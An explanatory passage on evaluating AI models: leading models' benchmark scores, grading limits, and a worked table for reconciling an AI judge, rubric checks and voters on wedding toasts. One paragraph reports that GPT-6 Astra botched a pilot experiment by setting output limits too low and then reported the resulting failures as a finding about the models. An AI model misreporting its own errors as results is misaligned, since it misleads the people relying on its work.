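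The leaders in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%, which Hong and colleagues stress is still failure. If a person had submitted the work, every task would have needed revision or a fresh start. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. GPT-6 Astra might earn credit under a rubric for running the experiment and writing it up, but its conclusion was wrong. The 65% score alone doesn't show whether the missing 35% reflects a lack of polish or a mistake like this one.

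Hong and colleagues say that a model can top a benchmark index and still fall short at real work partly because benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. In October the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on ones that called for judgement. Asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. METR similarly suggested in 2025 that automatic scoring had made models look more useful than they were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do coding tasks of about an hour on METR's benchmarks, yet AI tools had slowed developers down in a controlled trial that included many tasks of that length.

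The same approach works for the toast. Each kind of disagreement points to something different that the evaluator can examine.

| Disagreement | Possible causes | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| A toast passes every check and loses the vote | The specification omits something that people want | What the losing toasts have in common |
| A toast fails a check and wins the vote | The check is faulty, the requirement is too strict, or voters can't see the problem | The failed requirement, with the sibling |
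| The AI judge and the voters choose different toasts | The judge has its own taste, or the voters read too quickly | A random sample of the pairs on which they differ |
| Strangers like a toast and the sibling doesn't | It doesn't sound like the sibling, or it touches on something private | The sibling's reasons |

In 42 pairs from the earlier example, the judge chose A's toast and people chose B's. Suppose the evaluator reads all 42 and finds that 30 of A's toasts compare marriage to a railway. Subtracting six points would correct A's average, but the judge would still tend to choose railway toasts. A new rubric item, "Does the toast keep to plain, speakable language?", might change that, and the evaluator can test it on other pairs that people have judged.
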